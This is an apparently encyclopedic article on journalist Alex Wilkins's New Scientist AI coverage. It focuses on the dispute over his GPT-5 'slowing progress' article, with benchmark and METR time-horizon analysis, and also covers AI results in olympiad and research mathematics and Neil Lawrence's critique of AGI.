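# Alex Wilkins's New Scientist reporting on artificial intelligence

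## Alex Wilkins's work and what is known of it

Alex Wilkins is a journalist who covers physics, space and technology for New Scientist, a science and technology magazine. Wilkins's coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) has included news stories, longer pieces and a recurring column on AI research. An August 2025 news story on OpenAI's model GPT-5 drew a published rebuttal.

Live Forever Club's *Alex Wilkins* (2025), a profile on a membership website, lists a bachelor's degree in physics from King's College London and a master's in digital journalism from Goldsmiths, University of London, but gives no years for either. When the profile was last updated, on 19 February 2025, Wilkins was a news reporter with particular interests in AI, quantum computing and astronomy, and wrote a "bimonthly" AI column, which could mean every two months or twice a month. He also discussed his reporting on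 the podcast New Scientist Weekly, interviewed scientists for another podcast, Intelligence Squared, and hosted panels at events such as New Scientist Live.

A second biography, *Alex Wilkins*, is from Kirker Holidays, a travel company that lists him as a tour lecturer. It matches the first on his physics training and AI column, and adds that he had worked in science and technology journalism for more than six years. The page is undated, so the year he started cannot be calculated from it. People usually supply their own biographies of this kind, so the agreement between the two is only weak confirmation.

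Wilkins describes himself on the social network Bluesky as a "journalist with New Scientist", and he was still posting there about the magazine's articles on 20 August 2025 (Wilkins, 2025). This is the latest dated evidence of his job, and it is unconfirmed whether he still holds it at the end of 2026.

Outside New Scientist itself, the evidence on Wilkins's AI reporting consists of published responses, library catalogue records and his public posts. All of it is lopsided, because people tend to respond to articles they object to, catalogue records give an article's title and date but not its argument, and journalists' posts mostly advertise articles. These sources can show what Wilkins wrote on a particular occasion, but not how often he took a given position.

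The catalogue records confirm that Wilkins published two four-page pieces in 2024, *Proof of intelligence?* in the issue of 13 April and *We need to think differently about artificial intelligence* in the issue of 21 September, but contain very little else about them. The GPT-5 article is better documented, because Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a critical response to it and to similar coverage elsewhere, includes Wilkins's answer to a question about his evidence.

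### Terms used in the AI reporting

A large language model is an AI system that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are examples. These models handle text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In August 2025 Obsolete argued that reasoning models were making rapid gains in programming and mathematics that people without expertise in those fields could barely see. If so, a general magazine's readers would find their own experience of chatbots a poor guide to how fast AI was improving, and a reporter writing for them would have to rely on test scores instead.

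Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A result holds only for what the test covers, so a high mark on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, is no evidence that a model knows medicine. Benchmarks also miss much of what users notice. Obsolete gives the example of features that OpenAI's models gained after the launch of GPT-4, such as searching the internet, generating images and talking aloud.

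Live Forever Club credits Wilkins with reporting on "the frontiers of artificial general intelligence" (AGI) but doesn't say which definition of AGI it means. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* quotes a different definition from OpenAI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet OpenAI's definition but still fail at some tasks that a child can do, or at the many kinds of thinking that have no economic value. A report that AGI is near or far off therefore means little unless the writer specifies a definition.

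### Public posts, February to August 2025

A mirror of Wilkins's Bluesky account holds nineteen posts he wrote, dated from 19 February to 20 August 2025, and four reposts of other people's. All nineteen link to New Scientist articles. Ten are about astronomy and spaceflight, and only two are about AI. Each post has a card below it with the article's headline and, usually, a one-sentence summary. Magazine editors often write headlines and summaries, so only the text above the card can safely be attributed to Wilkins.

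The more pointed of the two AI posts, from 7 May, concerns Foresight, an AI model that researchers trained on 57 million National Health Service (NHS) medical records, roughly one for every person in England. According to New Scientist's summary, Foresight's makers claimed that it could help predict disease or hospitalisation rates, while others were concerned about the use of so many people's health records. Wilkins called training a model on such data "a massive legal and ethical grey area" and remarked that the researchers had done it anyway. He conceded that the model "might" one day help doctors predict disease, stressing the word with asterisks, but thought it unclear whether it could ever do so legally.

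Here Wilkins asserted the grey area in his own voice, whereas the magazine's card beneath his post attributed the concern to other people. Most of his doubt is about what researchers are allowed to do with patients' records, and that objection would stand even if Foresight predicted disease very accurately. The post is too short to name the law in question or give the makers' answer, so it shows how Wilkins framed the dispute but not whether the project was lawful.

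His other AI post, from 19 February, is on a lighter subject, a tool Microsoft researchers had demonstrated that generates footage of play from Bleeding Edge, a multiplayer online battle game. Wilkins described the results, without qualification, as full-length and physically accurate. New Scientist made a more modest claim in its summary, that footage with a consistent world and consistent rules could prove useful to game designers. Wilkins then asked whether the tool might lead to games designed entirely by AI, and answered "Probably not anytime soon."

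So he accepted the demonstration but doubted the extrapolation. He gave no reason in the post. One possible reason is that footage that follows the rules of Bleeding Edge imitates a game people have already designed, which is different from inventing new rules that people would enjoy playing by. His forecast is also hard to check because "anytime soon" doesn't specify a date.

Wilkins's posts on K2-18b, a planet outside the solar system, are a useful comparison because they follow one claim over more than three months. In the spring of 2025, a group of astronomers reported what they considered strong evidence of life there. They believed they had detected a biosignature, in this case molecules that must have a biological origin. Other astronomers disagreed. On 17 April, Wilkins wrote that sensational claims of life on another planet were "just that - claims". Verifying them would require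 work by independent groups, more data and serious consideration of non-biological explanations. This could take years, "or forever", he wrote.

Wilkins returned to the subject on 20 May, after the astronomers had reanalysed their data and found more molecules that could fit it. New Scientist's headline was that they had doubled down on their claim, while Wilkins wrote that the picture was getting "much, much murkier". These descriptions can both be true, since a team may stand by its conclusion even as its reanalysis adds candidate molecules and so makes it harder to identify any one of them as the explanation.

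By 28 July the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) had made new observations. Wilkins reported that they showed no strong evidence for the apparent biosignature, and that what had seemed the best hope for alien life was fading. This was a little more careful than the card's wording, that the new data suggested the biosignature "isn't there after all", because failing to find strong evidence for a molecule is a weaker result than finding that it is absent.

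The K2-18b posts are the best evidence of Wilkins's caution, because he named his conditions in April, before the later results arrived. But those results steadily weakened the original claim, so Wilkins, who began in doubt, never had to change his position. The posts therefore don't show how he would have treated a startling claim that held up.

In each of the five posts on Foresight, the Microsoft tool and K2-18b, Wilkins reports a claim or a result and then says what nobody has yet established. Depending on the post, he doubts whether a use of data is legal, whether a demonstration will lead to something bigger, or whether a measurement means what its discoverers think.

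The other fourteen posts make that harder. One of them might count as a sixth cautious post. On 20 August he recalled that cold fusion, the supposed room-temperature nuclear fusion of 1989, had collapsed after failed replications, then added that a new experiment had "resurrected its ghost". In most of the rest he reports a finding with little or no doubt. He says that a jacket that thins when its wearer sweats is good for rain or shine, that a strategy for the board game Guess Who? wins around 65% of the time, and that a computer inside a thread of fabric could record things about the body that a smartwatch can't.

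Wilkins overstated the evidence in one case. On 21 February he posted that the asteroid 2024 YR4, "which was on a collision course for Earth", would probably miss. Three days earlier, in an article listed by Live Forever Club, he had put the chance of an impact in 2032 at 3.1%, noting that more data might raise or lower the figure. An asteroid with a 97% chance of missing is not on a collision course in any ordinary sense. This was a small slip in a cheerful post, but a uniformly careful writer would not have made it.

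The pattern fits about as well with the common practice in science journalism of reporting a claim and then the challenge to it, and needn't reflect anything particular to Wilkins. Doubt appears in his posts mainly where the article itself was about a dispute, as with Foresight and K2-18b, and a reporter can hardly describe a dispute without mentioning the other side. He also reposted someone else's summary of a similar dispute. The company D-Wave had claimed that its quantum computers could do what no ordinary computer could, and the paper had just passed peer review, but two teams were now saying that ordinary computers had caught up.

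Only two of the posts are about AI. Both express doubt, but two posts are too few to show a tendency, and they clearly don't cover all his work on the subject. None of the mirror's four posts from August 2025 mentions his GPT-5 article of that month, the only piece of his AI reporting known to have caused an argument.

None of the nineteen posts deals with AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. No independent page found so far links Wilkins with that field or with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, so there is no basis for assigning him a position on AI risk.

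## Did GPT-5 show that AI progress was slowing?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Wilkins's New Scientist article about it was headlined "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". No public source shows whether Wilkins or an editor wrote the headline. Obsolete quotes Wilkins as writing that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, but that the difference on many benchmarks was "smaller than the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4".

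The sentence only compares test scores, which anyone can look up. The headline is a claim about the pace of the whole field, and inferring that from the scores requires assuming that a smaller rise in scores means slower progress. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote the critique in Obsolete, thought this inference was a mistake.

Lovely also thought the mistake had consequences. The New Yorker and the Financial Times had also asked whether AI was stalling, and an AI safety advocate reported that talk of GPT-5 as a failure had already spread through Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Trump soon allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Lovely gives the order of these events but no evidence that press coverage caused them, and doesn't link Wilkins's article to any decision.

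When Lovely asked which benchmarks the sentence referred to, Wilkins replied that it is hard to compare models released years apart, because researchers no longer use many of the old tests. He cited MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 gained only a few more points. He also cited the coding benchmark HumanEval, on which GPT-3 got nothing right, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

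### Why the old benchmarks could not show another leap

Both examples fit Wilkins's sentence. The gain on MMLU shrank from 42 points to a few, and the gain on HumanEval shrank from 67 points to about 26. Lovely objected that both tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so near the maximum that further gains could hardly show. GPT-4 had scored 86% on MMLU, which left only 14 points to gain, so a second gain of 42 was impossible. On HumanEval 33 points remained, about half of what GPT-4 had gained. Even if GPT-5 had answered every question on both tests correctly, its gains would have been smaller than GPT-4's. The comparison would have shown smaller gains even if AI progress had doubled in speed, so it is not evidence that progress slowed.

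Counting errors instead of correct answers partly avoids this problem. GPT-3 failed all of HumanEval's problems, GPT-4 failed 33% and GPT-5 failed 6.6%. GPT-4 made 67% fewer errors than GPT-3, and GPT-5 made 80% fewer than GPT-4, so GPT-5's improvement was larger by this measure.

The same calculation on MMLU supports Wilkins's view, though. GPT-4 cut the error rate from 56% to 14%, a reduction of three quarters, and GPT-5 would have needed to score 96.5% to match that. A score a few points above 86% is well short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's slightly earlier model o3 an MMLU score of 93%, and even that would only halve GPT-4's errors. Mistakes in the test's answer key could explain part of the shortfall, since a model that gives the right answer loses marks wherever the key is wrong.

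It isn't obvious which of these calculations to use. Epoch AI points out that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, nobody can say in general terms that one model was a bigger leap than another. That is a problem for both Lovely and Wilkins, but a bigger one for a headline about the whole field than for a remark about two tests.

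### Newer tests and time horizons

Lovely preferred tests on which scores could still rise. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real-world coding problems, GPT-4 Turbo (a version of GPT-4 from late 2023) solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. That gain of 62 points is close to the 67 points GPT-4 had gained on HumanEval. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

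These figures show that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but not whether that leap was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because Lovely gives no GPT-3 score for either test. The choice of test also affects how big a leap looks. Researchers adopt new benchmarks when current models do badly on them, which leaves the next generation a lot of room to improve. GPT-5 will therefore look like a much smaller step on a test that GPT-4 had nearly mastered than on one it failed. Epoch AI deliberately chose tests that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model struggled, and it found dramatic gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

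What the argument needs is a single measure that covers all three models. The best candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works it out:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length.
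2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The result measures task difficulty. It doesn't mean that the model works unaided for that long or can do every job of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

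Lovely cites METR's estimates of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In percentage terms the second increase was smaller (2,640% against 3,230%), and Lovely conceded that this "suggests a relative slowdown", while noting that GPT-5 had also taken five months less to arrive. Allowing for those five months removes the slowdown. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the growth, and dividing the months by it gives the doubling time:

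| Step | Months | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 33-fold | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 27-fold | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Epoch AI uses slightly different multiples, 36 and 25, which give doubling times of 6.6 and 6.2 months, and considers both steps consistent with the longer trend. The difference between the two steps is too small to count as a speed-up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a user of the LessWrong forum, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and found that doubling times changed by up to 10%, about the same as the gap between 6.7 and 6.1 months.

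One later finding does favour a slowdown. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Doubling the time horizon between two and 30 minutes therefore required little improvement. About 2.6 of GPT-5's 4.8 doublings fell in that range, compared with 1.3 of GPT-4's 5.1. Excluding those leaves GPT-4 with 3.7 doublings in 34 months (one every nine months) and GPT-5 with 2.2 in 29 months (one every 13 months).

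This correction is crude, because the range is not quite flat and Fithian's method also changes the horizons themselves. It still supports a slowdown between GPT-4 and GPT-5 better than either of Wilkins's benchmarks does. Nobody could have used it in August 2025, because Fithian published in October 2026.

### The case for a slowdown in August 2025

People were also disappointed that GPT-5 barely beat existing models. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) compared METR's figure for GPT-5 with one hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and one hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many subjects, the University of Edinburgh article reports a score of 42% for GPT-5, slightly below the 44% given for Grok 4.

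Lovely replied that the comparison was unfair because critics were measuring GPT-5 against rivals a few months old, whereas people had measured GPT-4 against much older technology. METR's figures support Lovely. METR added o3 to its page in April 2025 and GPT-5 less than four months later. Assuming steady growth, the difference between them implies a doubling time of a little over six months, which is about the usual pace. When companies release models every few months, each one will look like a small improvement even if the trend is steep.

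Within months of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, its users went from GPT-3.5, which had a time horizon of 36 seconds, to GPT-4, which had one of five minutes. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was proportionally more than three times as large, but OpenAI had already delivered much of it in earlier models. Lovely suggests that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which would probably have seemed more worthy of it.

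In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport offered a reason why progress might really be slowing. GPT-3 and GPT-4 got their abilities from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and each was much larger than the one before. After GPT-4, according to Newport, companies found that still larger pretraining runs brought diminishing returns. From about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to tuning a car you already own, and expected it to bring incremental improvements instead of more large leaps.

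Progress can continue at the same pace when the source of gains changes, so Newport's argument also depended on post-training being a weak or narrow source of gains. There was little evidence for this. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, despite their better benchmark scores. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but Lovely also took the general worry seriously, and mentioned a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can make programmers less productive while they believe the tools are helping.

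GPT-5 also disappointed people who had expected progress to speed up sharply. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from 20 August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two. He didn't conclude that AI was slowing. By his estimate, the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. If those figures are right, progress sped up towards the end of the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which the 6.1-month average doesn't show.

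In August 2025, a reporter had good reason to write that GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of its rivals and had fallen short of the expectations set by OpenAI's publicity. Newport's point about pretraining was a fair reason for doubt about future progress. But the claim that progress was already slowing, even softened by "suggest" in the headline, went beyond the evidence available at the time. METR had added GPT-5's time horizon to its page in the first week of August, and it was in line with the trend.

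### What happened after August 2025

AI progress sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that the best time horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. Twelve hours is roughly five times GPT-5's figure, and all of this growth came above 30 minutes, where Fithian's analysis doesn't discount doublings for being easy.

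The 12 hours is a rough estimate, because METR's test had begun to saturate. Few tasks were still difficult enough to be informative, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels results above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. Within a year, the measure that had avoided MMLU's problem in 2025 had developed a version of it. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

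The speed-up seems to have begun before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures from about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. This is a problem for Newport's argument, because reasoning models resulted from the shift to post-training that he expected to bring smaller gains. He seems to have been right that companies changed their methods, but he underestimated how much the new methods would improve the models.

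Progress accelerated further after GPT-5. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around that estimate is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. On this estimate, the months around GPT-5's release were slow only in comparison with what came afterwards.

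Like Wilkins's article, many forecasts underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, the month the article appeared, and expected faster progress than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but AI had reached 53% a year before then. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability, a stricter version of METR's measure, to rise from GPT-5's 25 minutes to three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April.

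Todd gives two reasons for his errors, both relevant to the GPT-5 dispute. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Measuring progress in percentage points therefore understates it when a test is new, much as Wilkins's examples understated it when scores were already close to the maximum.

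Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace they had predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

The doubts about usefulness have held up better than the doubts about speed. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, which isn't true of most work. For its November 2026 report, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

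Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps that large support Marcus's complaint that better scores don't translate directly into more useful models. But Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is hard to explain if customers weren't finding the newer models more useful. A gap between tests and real work also doesn't by itself show that progress was slowing. In Naam's figures, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work was still growing between June and October 2026, although much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

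## Mathematical ability and general intelligence

In August 2025, Wilkins published "AIs score top marks in mathematics" on page 10 of New Scientist's issue 3554. The article was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians try to prove their answers to six problems worth seven points each.

Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the written version of a lecture on AI in mathematics, reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 olympiad, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. OpenAI also announced a gold medal in 2025, according to an essay in Boston Review. The headline slightly overstated the result, since 35 points is seven short of full marks.

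### Two ways of writing a proof

DeepMind built AlphaProof, one of its 2024 systems, around Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is a formal proof, meaning that a computer program can check it line by line and reliably reject it if it has a gap. This is useful for training, because the system can search for proofs and have each attempt checked. But somebody first has to write the problem in Lean, along with all the mathematics it depends on. In January 2026, Lean's main library, Mathlib, still had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use often.

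In 2025 the DeepMind and OpenAI models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The proofs no longer had to be translated into Lean, but without Lean's automatic check, people had to read and mark them. The change wasn't necessary for a gold medal. The Lean project's own timeline lists 2025 medals for two systems that used Lean, a gold for Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover.

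Yang-Hui He says First Proof, a test that requires full proofs of research problems, comes in batches of only ten because research proofs, unlike the six proofs in an olympiad, are not easy to mark by hand. FrontierMath has hundreds of problems because each requires a single exact number instead of a proof.

### What the medals showed about research

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, whereas a research problem may be impossible to solve with existing methods. Scientists at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences made similar points, collected in the institute's *AI at the Olympiad*, after AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Mikhail Burtsev told the Financial Times that the "steeper challenge" was discovering new mathematics that settles an unanswered question. Yang-Hui He told New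 Scientist that AlphaGeometry would need far more mathematical knowledge and the ability to tell when a theorem was provable or interesting. Thomas Fink argued in The Times that AI lacked the intuition on which mathematical progress depends.

The London Institute page doesn't name the New Scientist reporter, and neither does the Boston Review essay, which also quotes the magazine on AI and mathematics. There is no basis for crediting Wilkins with either New Scientist article.

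The doubters were right about the AI of 2025. FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of problems that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Scores on it were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025 and had reached only about 10% by October, so in the summer of the gold medals, publicly available models were failing at least nine in ten of these problems. A reader who took the medals as a sign that AI could already do research would have been badly misled at the time, but by the summer of 2026 the best models scored about 90%.

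Yang-Hui He concludes from this that AI can now solve the typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, which seems too strong. The people who set Tier 4 problems know the answers, and a model can get the right number without being able to prove it. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also has a set of 49 problems that were unsolved when mathematicians submitted them. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of these, and people working with AI had solved another five. Ten out of 49 is remarkable for problems of that kind, but far below 90%.

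A larger test uses the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom put more than a thousand of them on a website, which AI companies began to use as a benchmark. In May 2026 a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried (under 3%), at a few hundred dollars each. Most of the problems that AI had solved by then were minor.

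The unit distance problem is a significant one. It is to find the greatest number of pairs, among *n* points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows barely faster than *n* itself. More precisely, for any power above 1, even 1.01, it eventually stays below *n* raised to that power. Mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before.

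Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that if a person had submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

This fully met Burtsev's challenge. It also counts against Fink's argument, because the experts' intuition about the conjecture had been wrong. Half of Yang-Hui He's original doubt remains, though, because people chose the question. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* he writes that professional mathematicians prompted nearly all the big results of 2026, and that AI has not yet posed a major conjecture of its own that is both clear and hard enough for other mathematicians to work on. He is neutral on whether it ever will.

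### Proofs that nobody has read

As AI produced more mathematics, checking it became the bottleneck. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Lean could not have caught this because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were now posting 100-to-200-page papers that AI had written and checked and that no human would ever read.

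On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Yang-Hui He says there is general agreement that the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. He complains that OpenAI had not checked them all or formalised them all in Lean.

That would have been possible because AI had become good at translating proofs into formal language, a step that had once held formal proof back. In August an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of about 120 pages. It then translated its own proof into Lean, so mathematicians could have both a readable argument and a machine check of the same result.

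The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with only the machine check. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough *s*, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to other values, including complex numbers. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on a single line, where the real part of *s* is ½. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a known smooth estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

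Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August 2026 Claude had fallen short of a proof but made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge explained the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

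The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out what they checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, not a subtly different and easier one. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved reliable. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a whole family of similar functions, but the certificate is for the original hypothesis.

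The Riemann proof is correct, but hardly anyone can explain why it works. Alpöge's outline made no sense to experts in the field, one of whom told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". The Boston Review essay had already argued that proof checkers guarantee validity but don't make anyone wiser, and that mathematicians mostly want understanding. The proof is an especially clear example of this problem. People may still come to understand its ideas, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that to take years.

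It is also less clear what the model did by itself. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he had spent months guiding it. Quanta Magazine judged that the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need his expertise. The unit distance counterexample is a smaller achievement but better evidence of what AI can do without an expert's help.

Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

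### Neil Lawrence's case against AGI

Treating these results as steps towards AGI assumes that AGI is a coherent goal. The subject of Wilkins's September 2024 piece may well have denied that it is. The catalogue prints the piece's title, "We need to think differently about artificial intelligence", in quotation marks, as if someone had said it, but doesn't name the speaker.

The piece appears to be an interview with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, though no independent source confirms this. The timing fits, because Lawrence's book *The Atomic Human* came out in the United States on 4 September 2024, 17 days before the date of the issue. The argument below is Lawrence's, and Wilkins may not share it, since reporters also interview people they disagree with.

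Lawrence calls AGI "an absurd notion" in an interview with Phelan, in *AI is not our enemy*, and compares it to an "artificial general vehicle" that is right for every journey, whether to the shop at the end of your road or to New York. No such vehicle exists, because the best vehicle depends on where you are going. Lawrence thinks the same is true of intelligence, which can be good or bad only for a purpose.

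Lawrence gave a fuller version of this argument on Koetsier's podcast *AGI*. The transcript is machine-made, so the exact wording is uncertain. He argues that vehicles specialise because their strengths conflict, so a van that carries more is heavier and slower. He sees similar conflicts in thinking. Some people plan and others improvise, and which approach works better depends on how uncertain the task turns out to be. Since people have to choose an approach before they know that, nobody gets the benefits of both. Lawrence concludes that there are many intelligences, each suited to something, and no single ranking with one at the top.

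Lawrence traces the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who introduced the term "general intelligence", and through him to the eugenicist Francis Galton, who wanted to rank people by intelligence as one might by height. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the idea, but a concept with an ugly history can still describe something real, so the argument against the ladder has to rest on the trade-offs.

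Lawrence has a separate argument that machines can't fully replace human intelligence. Founders' Community's *Community Insights*, which summarizes a talk he gave in Cambridge, describes human brains as powerful, efficient computers with very poor bandwidth. Computers can exchange information 30 million times faster than people according to Phelan, or 300 million times faster according to the podcast transcript. Because we can tell each other so little, we have learned to guess what other people want and to rely on a shared culture. Lawrence believes these limitations make human intelligence distinctive, and machines don't have them.

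Even if that is right, it only shows that a machine would think differently from us. It could still do the same work.

### The reply from range

The usual answer to the vehicle analogy is that AGI doesn't have to be the best tool for every job. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, define AGI by the range of cognitive tasks it can do. By this definition, AGI can be worse than a specialist at every task if it is good enough at each one. The definition also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. (DeepMind endowed Lawrence's professorship, though he doesn't work for the company.)

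Software avoids some of the trade-offs that limit vehicles. A van can't turn into a bicycle when it reaches a narrow lane, but a language model can hand a calculation to another program or a proof to Lean, and several copies of it can work as provers and checkers on the same problem. Lawrence could reply that having many tools doesn't tell the system which one to use, and that the planner and the improviser still have to commit too early. But a computer system can often try both approaches and keep the one that works. This takes more computing time, which is a much smaller problem than a conflict that can't be resolved.

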